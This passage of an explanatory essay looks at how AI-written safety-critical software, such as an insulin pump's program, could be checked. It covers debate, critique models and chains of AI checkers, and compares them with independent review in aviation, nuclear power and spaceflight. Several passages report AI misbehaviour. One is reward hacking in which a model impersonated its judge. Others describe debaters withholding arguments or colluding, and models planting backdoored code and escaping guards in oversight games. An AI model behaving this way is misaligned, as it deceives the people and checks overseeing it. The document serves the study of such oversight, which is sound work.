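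Another approach replaces proof with probability. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. A system that uses it can become very confident that its theory will produce no contradiction in proofs up to some enormous length, and can learn to trust its own later probabilities. Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, because it limits only what a theory can prove.

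Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch first results on when probabilistic systems would choose to leave themselves unchanged. One result covers a system that chooses its whole plan of action at once and whose success depends only on what it does. They find this result unsatisfying because the system has no later decisions to trust. Another result allows separate decisions but assumes that they already work well together, which is close to assuming the trust the result was meant to explain.

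The pump's maker can usually avoid this problem. Löb's theorem prevents A from proving in general that whatever B proves is true, but A can still check any particular proof that B writes. If B supplies a proof in T that a program never exceeds the prescribed dose, A can check every line and confirm that the claim is a theorem of T. Two AI systems can check each other's proofs this way any number of times. Neither has to prove that T is consistent, because engineers accept T on other grounds, such as its long use in mathematics without a known contradiction.

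Most AI checkers do not rely on proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2014 that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning instead of logic. If a language model reads a pump program and approves it, the maker has to worry about the model's error rate, which Löb's theorem does not affect.

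## Debate, critique and chains of AI checkers

A language model's error rate depends partly on what else it reads. A checker that misses a dropped decimal point in a pump program may recognise the fault if another model points to the line. Several methods of supervising AI systems rely on this. Developers reward one system for finding faults in another's work, so a weaker judge, a person or a model, only has to decide whether a particular fault is real.

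### Faults that are easy to find and faults that are not

These methods assume that finding and confirming a fault in finished work is easier than producing work without faults. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example in which this holds. One model submits a large code change, and a second claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

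The assumption fails for some claims about prime numbers. Suppose a number is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors. A dishonest model claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The test shows that at least one of these ten statements is false. To find out which, the model's opponent would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that, although confirming a factor takes only one division.

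A pump program can have faults that are easy to find, such as mishandling the entry ".2", which anyone can test by typing it. It can also have faults that appear only after a rare sequence of alarms, keystrokes and battery changes, and these may be as hard for a second model to find as they were for the first to avoid.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to argue with each other in front of a judge. For the pump, it would work like this:

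1. Two models, Alice and Bob, receive the same question, such as whether the program is safe.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, developers can ask either model for an answer without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training should make both models more honest.

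A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument. If Bob says that the program reads ".2" as 2, Alice must answer that point and loses if she changes the subject to the alarms. The judge doesn't see every argument about the program, but if both models argue well, the line they follow should lead to the point that decides the question.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how much this could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Suppose Alice makes one statement x about question q, and Bob makes one reply y. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when:

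there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single answer with its supporting evidence is limited to NP, which most experts believe is much smaller.

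Counting primes shows how debate can reduce the judge's work. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that every problem a debate can decide can be decided by a debate in which the number of places the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

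The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. In their own, much simpler experiment, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest search program took turns choosing the pixels.

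### Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

Researchers call the example with ten ranges of factors an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in experiments. Ordinary debate fails here because Bob has to name the false statement to win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover–estimator debate gives Bob a different job:

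1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice scores in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten as well, his error falls to about one point, so she gains very little from an argument she cannot support.

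This makes honest arguments harder to defend, because Bob can also give low probabilities to true claims. The method therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions hold despite small doubts about their parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. Safety arguments are often easier to overturn. If a pump is safe only when the maker has controlled every one of 100 hazards, a single mistake overturns the conclusion, and ρ is 100. The maker can lower ρ by adding overlapping protections, so that the pump stays safe if one fails.

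If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim, she can win honestly whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward low without much more computing power than she has, as long as each step has only a few smaller claims. In July 2026, the researchers corrected an error in the definition of stability used in an early version of the proof.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and wins, or picks one of her smaller claims at random, using suitable weights. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of 99 papers support her, at least a quarter of the papers she cites do not, so Bob has at least that chance of picking one of them. If she says that 50 of the 99 support her, one mistake could reverse the majority, so Bob can reject the argument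 as too sensitive.

With three levels of such claims, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 290 debates would give him a 99% chance, whereas checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. For the pump with 100 essential hazards, his chance of picking the one false claim would be only 1 in 100 at each level, so debate would be no better than searching through all the claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers.

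In these theories, honesty is the best strategy, but models may not learn it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with only about a billion parameters in prover–estimator debate on reading questions. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information. Much larger models might learn differently.

### Judges with and without a debate

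*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with people and AI models as judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological topic, then chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or hearing from a single adviser who argued for one of the statements.

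| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with a weighted vote, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for a safety decision. People started below 50% because the experiment was designed so that about half of them would begin with a false belief about the topic. The AI judges in the table were much more accurate to begin with and had less to gain. Claude's decline could also be chance (p = 0.068). Across the study's other settings, most weaker models gained little from debate.

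*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain for people judging claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly after they heard from one adviser. AI judges playing people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%, so AI judges are not always at a disadvantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks shifted human judges' verdicts by 8.6 points, whichever side used them.

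### Faults that neither debater raises

Debate gives a model a reason to reveal a fault it has noticed, but does not help it notice one. If the debaters, Alice and Bob, are copies of a model that always overlooks a leading decimal point, neither will mention it. The judge may then read a careful argument about the alarms and approve the pump. Using two different models would reduce this risk, but models from different companies also share many errors.

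Most debate experiments cannot measure this problem well. Carro and colleagues gave one debater the true statement to defend, so somebody always argued for the right answer. The pump's maker could order Bob to argue that the program is unsafe, but could not tell him to mention a fault nobody knows about. Bob would have to find faults himself or invent them.

Debaters might also stay silent about a fault they know of. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry that models could withhold good counterarguments during training to keep people from learning them. Training can reinforce only the arguments that models try, so the silence could last. A debater has a strong incentive to reveal the fault because doing so would win the debate, but two copies of one model may share a reason to hide it. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting such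 behaviour but no reliable method yet.

Prover–estimator debate is better suited to flaws that the debaters suspect but cannot locate. If neither debater suspects a flaw, Bob, the estimator, would give the false claim a high probability. He has a reason to be more cautious only if people's judgements in earlier debates have shown that similar claims are often wrong.

### Critique models and weaker supervisors

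A method that uses less computation leaves out most of the debate. One model gives an answer, a second writes a critique, and a judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of the pairings, cutting the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

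In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers less often once they had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pump's maker could test for both problems before relying on a critic.

Critics can also protect a judge whose verdicts developers use for training. A model that trains against a weaker judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Without a critic, the model came to insert text impersonating the judge or a critic into almost every answer, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that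 level.

Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, which shows that a weaker supervisor can train a model to outperform it. The same model played both the critic and the model being criticised, and its critiques were still useful. However, the critic learned to overwhelm the judge with long critiques, which the researchers expect to happen by default. They stopped this by limiting the length of the critiques.

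Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* gives similar results without training. The researchers sampled many answers from a model and picked the ones the judge rated highest. On some programming problems this lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the decline. Selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no measurable further gain, though the main test had only 28 questions. The earlier *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points.

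### The arithmetic of a chain

If a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, developers could build a chain in which people check the first model, that model helps check a stronger one, and so on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one version, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback that helps train more capable models.

Suppose each step preserves safety with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that ten steps all preserve it is:

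0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Each of the ten steps would have to succeed about 98.95% of the time for the whole chain to reach 90%, and about 99.9% of the time for it to reach 99%.

If the steps fail for the same reasons, the chain can do better than 60%. For example, if the training method has a 95% chance of working at every step and otherwise fails at every step, the whole chain has the same 95% chance of success as each step. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever fail together, the ten 5% risks add up to 50%, and the chain succeeds half the time.

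The chain is less reliable when checkers that are supposed to back each other up make the same errors. Suppose every new model starts with a dangerous fault, and two checkers each miss it 22.4% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 5% of the time, which gives the 95% success rate per step. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both miss it about 12% of the time, and the chance that all ten steps succeed falls from 60% to about 28%.

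Shared blind spots can also prevent recovery. Suppose outside checkers have an even chance, at each step, of finding and repairing a fault that an earlier step let through. After ten steps, the chance that the current model is safe is about 91%. If the outside checkers have the same blind spot as the chain, they repair nothing, and the chance is 60%, as it would be without them.

The steps may also get harder. If the success rate starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point at each step, to 86% at the tenth, the chain succeeds only 37% of the time.

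### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to replace invented probabilities with measured ones. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the guard's score in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is:

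p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then estimated how each score rises with a model's general ability, measured by a separate Elo rating. For a chain, they divided the gap in general ability into n equal steps and multiplied together the guard's chances of winning each step. Adding steps makes each one easier for the guard to win, but the guard has to win more of them.

For example, suppose the guard's role is easier, so a guard beats an opponent of equal general ability ten times out of eleven, a 400-point advantage. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point to both players' scores. Against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps succeed 58% of the time, but ten succeed only 31%, so a longer chain is not always safer.

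With the measured scores and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates for a 400-point gap were:

| Game | Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for larger gaps. Backdoor Code is the closest to the pump. In that game, stronger models improved more at planting faults than at spotting them, mostly because they got better at making faults that worked rather than at hiding them.

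These figures are rough because the games simplify real oversight, the models are from 2025 or earlier, and multiplying the steps' success rates ignores shared errors. Engels and colleagues also assume that debaters oppose each other, although advanced ones might work together to deceive the judge. Still, the best result is a failure rate close to 50%, far above what regulators accept for aircraft.

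### Delegating safety research to AI systems

Some researchers want AI systems to do most of the work of making later systems safe, including alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which AI agents help build a safety case for each new generation of agents and take over more of the research each time. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand the main responsibility to them.

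Joe Carlsmith supports a careful version of this in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, arguing that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest because people can check it with experiments or formal methods. AI systems could do much of that work first, and the results could help people automate the conceptual research safely. This answers the objection that people would have to trust the agents completely from the start. AI agents could also test far more ideas than human researchers have time for.

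*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that using AI agents to automate alignment research could fail catastrophically even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, so supervisors may not notice when it is wrong. The agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly mistaken, and developers could release a dangerous system because of it.

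A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that research on making AI more capable has outside measures of success, such as revenue, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from releasing a dangerous one. These are good reasons to expect capability research to speed up before alignment research does, though they apply less to the experimental work that Carlsmith wants to automate first.

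The two sides mainly disagree about whether success on research that people can check will carry over to research that they cannot. Researchers could test this by giving agents conceptual problems whose answers experts know but have not published, and counting the convincing wrong answers. The test would still cover only problems that people have solved.

### Where the chain needs outside evidence

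Buhl and colleagues outline a safety case for an AI research agent trained by debate, showing where such a plan would need outside evidence. The agent would work in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, send back a research paper, and then be reset. Developers would have to show that training had taught the agent to debate well, that good debating requires honesty, that the agent stays honest in use, and that its remaining mistakes could not add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make this case convincingly yet.

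In the outline, people, or models trained to imitate people's judgements, decide the small questions at the end of each debate. Random mistakes in these decisions should cancel out during training, but systematic ones would not. If every judge wrongly believes that a confirmation screen reliably catches wrong doses, training will reward both debaters for relying on that belief, and further rounds of debate will not correct it. To find the mistake, someone would have to watch pump users and count how many wrong doses they confirm.

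Developers must also measure a chain's checkers again at every generation. A 95% success rate for one generation's checkers doesn't establish the rate for the next, which must examine more capable models. Developers could plant new faults, run the inputs that debaters dispute, and check any formal claims with a proof checker's kernel. People or older tools outside the chain should choose some of these tests, because a model that has inherited a blind spot probably won't design tests for it.

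A laboratory can test an insulin pump's control program by typing in ".2" and measuring the insulin that comes out, whichever generation of AI wrote the program. Nobody yet has a comparable way to measure whether a research plan will keep the next generation of AI systems safe.

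## Independent review in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

Nobody can test an airliner or a reactor in every situation it may face, so the industries that build them ask people outside the design team to examine the design. Safety standards specify how independent of the team those reviewers must be.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The usual definition comes from IEEE's *Standard for System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016), known as IEEE 1012. IEEE is a professional body for engineers. NASA's *IV&V Overview* explains the three parts of the definition (IV&V stands for independent verification and validation):

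- Technical independence means that reviewers use their own expertise to assess the product, separately from the developer.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the review. It decides which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue.
- Financial independence means that a separate organisation controls the budget for the review.

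A checker can have one of these and lack the others. The table applies them to four possible checkers of the pump's program.

| Checker | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model that wrote the program, run again by the regulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unrelated AI model that the maker instructs and pays for | Yes | No | No |
| An outside laboratory that plans its own tests and bills the maker | Yes | Yes | No |
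| A regulator's engineer who sees only the maker's summary | Very little | Yes | Yes |

Models that are technically independent in this sense can still make correlated errors, so the maker would have to measure how often an unrelated model misses the same faults.

Managerial independence matters even when the checker is good. Suppose an AI checker wrongly approves an unsafe pump program in 10% of runs, and the maker can run it as often as it likes. If the errors are independent, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one approval, which the maker could put in its safety case. A regulator could prevent this without making the checker more accurate, either by doing the runs itself or by requiring a record of every run.

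### Stricter rules for higher stakes

Safety standards require more independence where a fault would do more harm. IEEE 1012 sets its requirements by "integrity level", and the 2012 edition includes a sample scheme for choosing the level by risk (IEEE, 2012).

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, based on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, such as checking that the code matches its requirements. The standard requires independence for some of these objectives.

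| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, but the number requiring independence rises sixfold. For the most dangerous software, the standard's main additional requirement is that different people do much of the same checking.

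Independence in DO-178C means that someone other than the author does the check. The rule does not require financial independence, so that person may work for the same company. A tool can also do the check, but if nobody checks its output, the developer must first qualify the tool by providing evidence that it does that particular job reliably. An AI checker could in principle be used in aircraft certification this way, but a language model whose verdict can change from one run to the next would be hard to qualify.

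IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, has four safety levels. At the highest, a protection system that is rarely called on may fail no more than about once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor should belong to a separate organisation. At the lowest, an independent person may assess the system's safety. At the two levels in between, how independent the assessor should be depends partly on how new and complex the design is and how much experience the designers have with similar ones. By that reasoning, a program written by an AI system would need a more independent assessor than a familiar program that does the same job.

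Nuclear regulators also have rules about common-mode failure, in which one shared cause disables several supposedly separate components. Since 1993, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy has required designers of digital protection systems to analyse what would happen if a software fault disabled all the identical channels during an accident. If the fault could stop a safety function, the plant needs a different way of protecting the reactor, and the designers must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable that too. The Commission's guidance suggests ways to make the two systems differ, such as using different design teams, equipment, software and measured signals.

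With this approach, designers do not need to estimate an error correlation, because they start by assuming that the shared failure has happened. The pump's maker could likewise assume that all three of its AI checkers had missed the same fault and ask what would still prevent an overdose.

### NASA's programme

NASA set up its Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) programme in 1993, after recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The programme's staff assess software that other engineers have written. NASA's Mission Support Directorate funds the programme, although the projects under review can pay for extra services. This makes the reviewers largely independent of the projects financially, but both belong to the same agency.

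The programme concentrates on the riskiest software. According to the NASA inspector general's report *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, the Office of the Chief Engineer selects projects each year by how likely they are to fail and how bad the consequences could be. The reviewers then rank each system's functions by risk to decide which to examine most closely.

This selection works only if NASA knows about all of its software, because a project it overlooks would get no independent review. An earlier audit, NASA OIG's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), found that the agency had not ensured that all relevant projects were assessed for review and could not provide a complete list of them.

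NASA credits the programme with finding serious errors earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, and with reducing rework. Its evidence comes mostly from experience rather than measurement. NASA's software handbook reports that well into the operation of the shuttle and the International Space Station, new tools and perspectives revealed problems that could have endangered the crew, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

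The benefit of independent review would be difficult to measure. A high count of faults could mean that the reviewers were good or that the developers were careless. Comparing reviewed projects with unreviewed ones would also be misleading, because NASA deliberately sends the riskiest projects for review. A fairer test would be to plant known faults in a sample of projects and count how many more the independent reviewers found than the developers' checks did.

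### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996 with two guidance units, one active and one as a backup. They had identical hardware and ran identical software. The official inquiry, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), established what went wrong:

1. Each unit calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and tried to convert it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large.
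2. The software treated this as a failure and shut down the unit's processor, as its specification required.
3. The backup unit failed first, about 30 seconds after lift-off. The active unit failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up and exploded.

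The calculation aligned the guidance unit before launch and served no purpose in flight. Engineers had designed it to keep running for a while so that Ariane 4, the previous rocket, could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it because the software had worked well. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large for its 16 bits.

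An identical backup protects against random hardware faults, which rarely affect both units on the same flight. A design fault is in both units from the start, so a third or fourth identical unit would have failed too.

The programme's reviews involved all the major partners as well as external experts, and dealt successfully with thousands of problems. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error, but protected only four to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was wrong for the horizontal-speed variable. The source code included no explanation for the decision, and the inquiry concluded that the volume of documentation had effectively, though unintentionally, hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

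The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. The project had planned to include the real units in a simulation of the whole flight, which could have made up for the missing test. In 1992 it dropped that plan and simulated the units in software instead, partly because they had supposedly been fully tested on their own.

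These reviews most lacked technical independence. The external experts worked outside the project, but they relied on documents written by people who took the important assumption for granted. Another expert with the same documents could have correctly confirmed that the software met its specification. Someone who asked for a test with the new trajectory would have learned much more. The inquiry found that engineers could have run such a test on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals, and that the test would have exposed the fault.

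The inquiry recommended that people from outside the project help review specifications, code and the documents that justify them. It also recommended that reviewers consider the substance of arguments instead of just checking that someone had done the verification. An AI or human reviewer who only confirmed that tests had been completed would not meet the second recommendation.

The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) set out the agency's response, which included using more real equipment in tests, simulating real trajectories and deliberately overlapping successive stages of testing. Previously, each stage had checked only what earlier stages could not. That saved effort, but when one stage left something out, later stages were not designed to catch it.

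### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes also came from reusing earlier work, but much of the relevant information never reached the outside reviewers. New software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet more than 20 times before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, the same kind of failure caused an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people.

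The FAA certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Regulators around the world delegate because manufacturers have expertise they lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, accepted that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly. But Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated that too.

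Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after this change. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and concluded that no update was needed. It also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the aircraft after each one.

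The FAA could not easily challenge these assumptions. The descriptions of MCAS were spread across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis, but the details and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board responsible for training lacked full information about the system.

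According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing was not required to give the FAA this result, and did not. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated activations and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the agency.

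These Boeing employees had expertise but lacked managerial and financial independence because they worked for the company whose aircraft they were assessing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on them, and found that company procedures required them to try to solve a problem internally before involving FAA specialists. The FAA's engineers had a separate employer and budget, but they knew too little about MCAS to form their own judgement, so they lacked technical independence in practice. According to the House report, FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request, which suggests that the agency's managerial independence was weaker than it looked.

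Another Boeing delegate under the same pressure, or another FAA engineer with the same summary, would probably have added little. Someone with the full design and the simulator result would have been much better placed to object. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to design changes that improved safety. It made this judgement after the crashes had exposed the problem, but the single sensor was a basic feature of the design that a reviewer could have questioned without unusual insight.

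The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the arrangement did not make Boeing's delegates independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the resulting recommendations, two of which remain listed as open. One of the two is for the agency to update its rule on modified aircraft to deal with new technology in old designs.

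Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. In February 2021, the chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) pressed the FAA to implement it without delay.

### What a reviewer does besides give a verdict

Both inquiries describe reviewing as more than simple approval or rejection. A good reviewer asks for evidence that the maker did not offer, such as a test on the new trajectory. A reviewer also questions the specification, can refuse approval, and is accountable for the decision. AI checkers could do some of this work well.

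Searching a large body of documents is the most promising example. On Ariane 5, an assumption was lost among too many documents, and on the 737 MAX, the description of one system was spread across several. A language model can read them all and list every place where the software assumes that a number will stay below some limit. Engineers could then check each one. The Ariane inquiry recommended almost exactly this search for implicit assumptions.

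An AI checker could also ask for missing evidence. It could point out that no test of the guidance unit used Ariane 5's trajectory, or that nobody had timed pilots' responses to repeated MCAS activations. But the maker would have to answer only if a law or contract required it. If Boeing could lawfully keep the simulator result to itself, a more capable reviewer would not have received it either.

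Questioning a specification takes knowledge from outside it. A model might use the fact that rockets differ in their trajectories, or that people sometimes type ".2" for a dose, to check whether the designers had considered this. It would be less likely to have information about a change that engineers had agreed on in a meeting. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2024 that writing and validating safety requirements still needs human skill and experience, even though modern notations allow some automatic checks. Language models have improved considerably since then, and researchers could now test the claim by removing requirements from old specifications and counting how many of the omissions a model identifies.

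Whether a checker can refuse to certify a product depends more on institutions than on the checker's ability. Unlike an employee, an AI checker has no career that a manager can threaten. But a maker that controls the checker can change its instructions, replace it with a more lenient model or ignore its verdict. A refusal is effective only if someone outside the maker's control can stop the product from being sold. The law could make an AI checker's refusal effective, for example by requiring a regulator to investigate it before allowing a sale.

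An AI system cannot take on responsibility as an engineer or a company can. An engineer can lose a licence, and a company can lose its permission to operate or be ordered to pay damages. These consequences give them a reason to check more carefully before signing, and give injured people someone to hold to account.

### Regulators' positions on AI

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with simpler, conventionally built guards, because engineers cannot yet work out a trained system's behaviour from its internals. Engineers already do much the same when they use bought-in software of uncertain origin in a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

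Aviation regulators are approaching AI gradually. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety advises against treating AI systems as if they were people, because responsibility has to stay with the humans who design and use them. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, because a certificate for one version may not apply to the next. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. These focus on machine-learning systems that assist or work alongside people, and leave more autonomous systems for later.

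In joint advice published in 2024, nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada suggested managing AI according to how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be. A tool that sorts maintenance records would therefore need far less scrutiny than one that can change a reactor's settings. This approach resembles the graded levels in older standards.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled medical devices to describe the model and its data, report the device's performance in different groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor it in use. The FDA can also authorise certain future changes to a model in advance, if the maker specifies them and says how it will test them. A company whose pump uses AI to choose doses could then update the model within those limits without applying again each time.

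AI has also started to help with certification paperwork. In 2025 the US government's Idaho National Laboratory began working with Microsoft on a tool that drafts safety documents for nuclear licence applications, subject to human review. That June the FDA gave its staff, including scientific reviewers, a language-model assistant called Elsa, which can summarise documents and compare product labels.

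These uses leave the decision with people, but they could weaken a review. Suppose the pump's maker uses a language model to write its safety case, and the regulator uses the same model to summarise it. If the model misses the same hazard both times, the regulator's engineer will read a summary that omits it. The regulator would still have its own staff and budget, but it would lose some of its technical independence, and it might not know which model the maker had used.

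## Human review of AI systems

A regulator's engineer who reads the pump maker's whole safety case, without a model's summary, will still miss some hazards. Her approval adds most to the AI checkers' approvals if she tends to catch the hazards they miss.

### Whether people miss different faults

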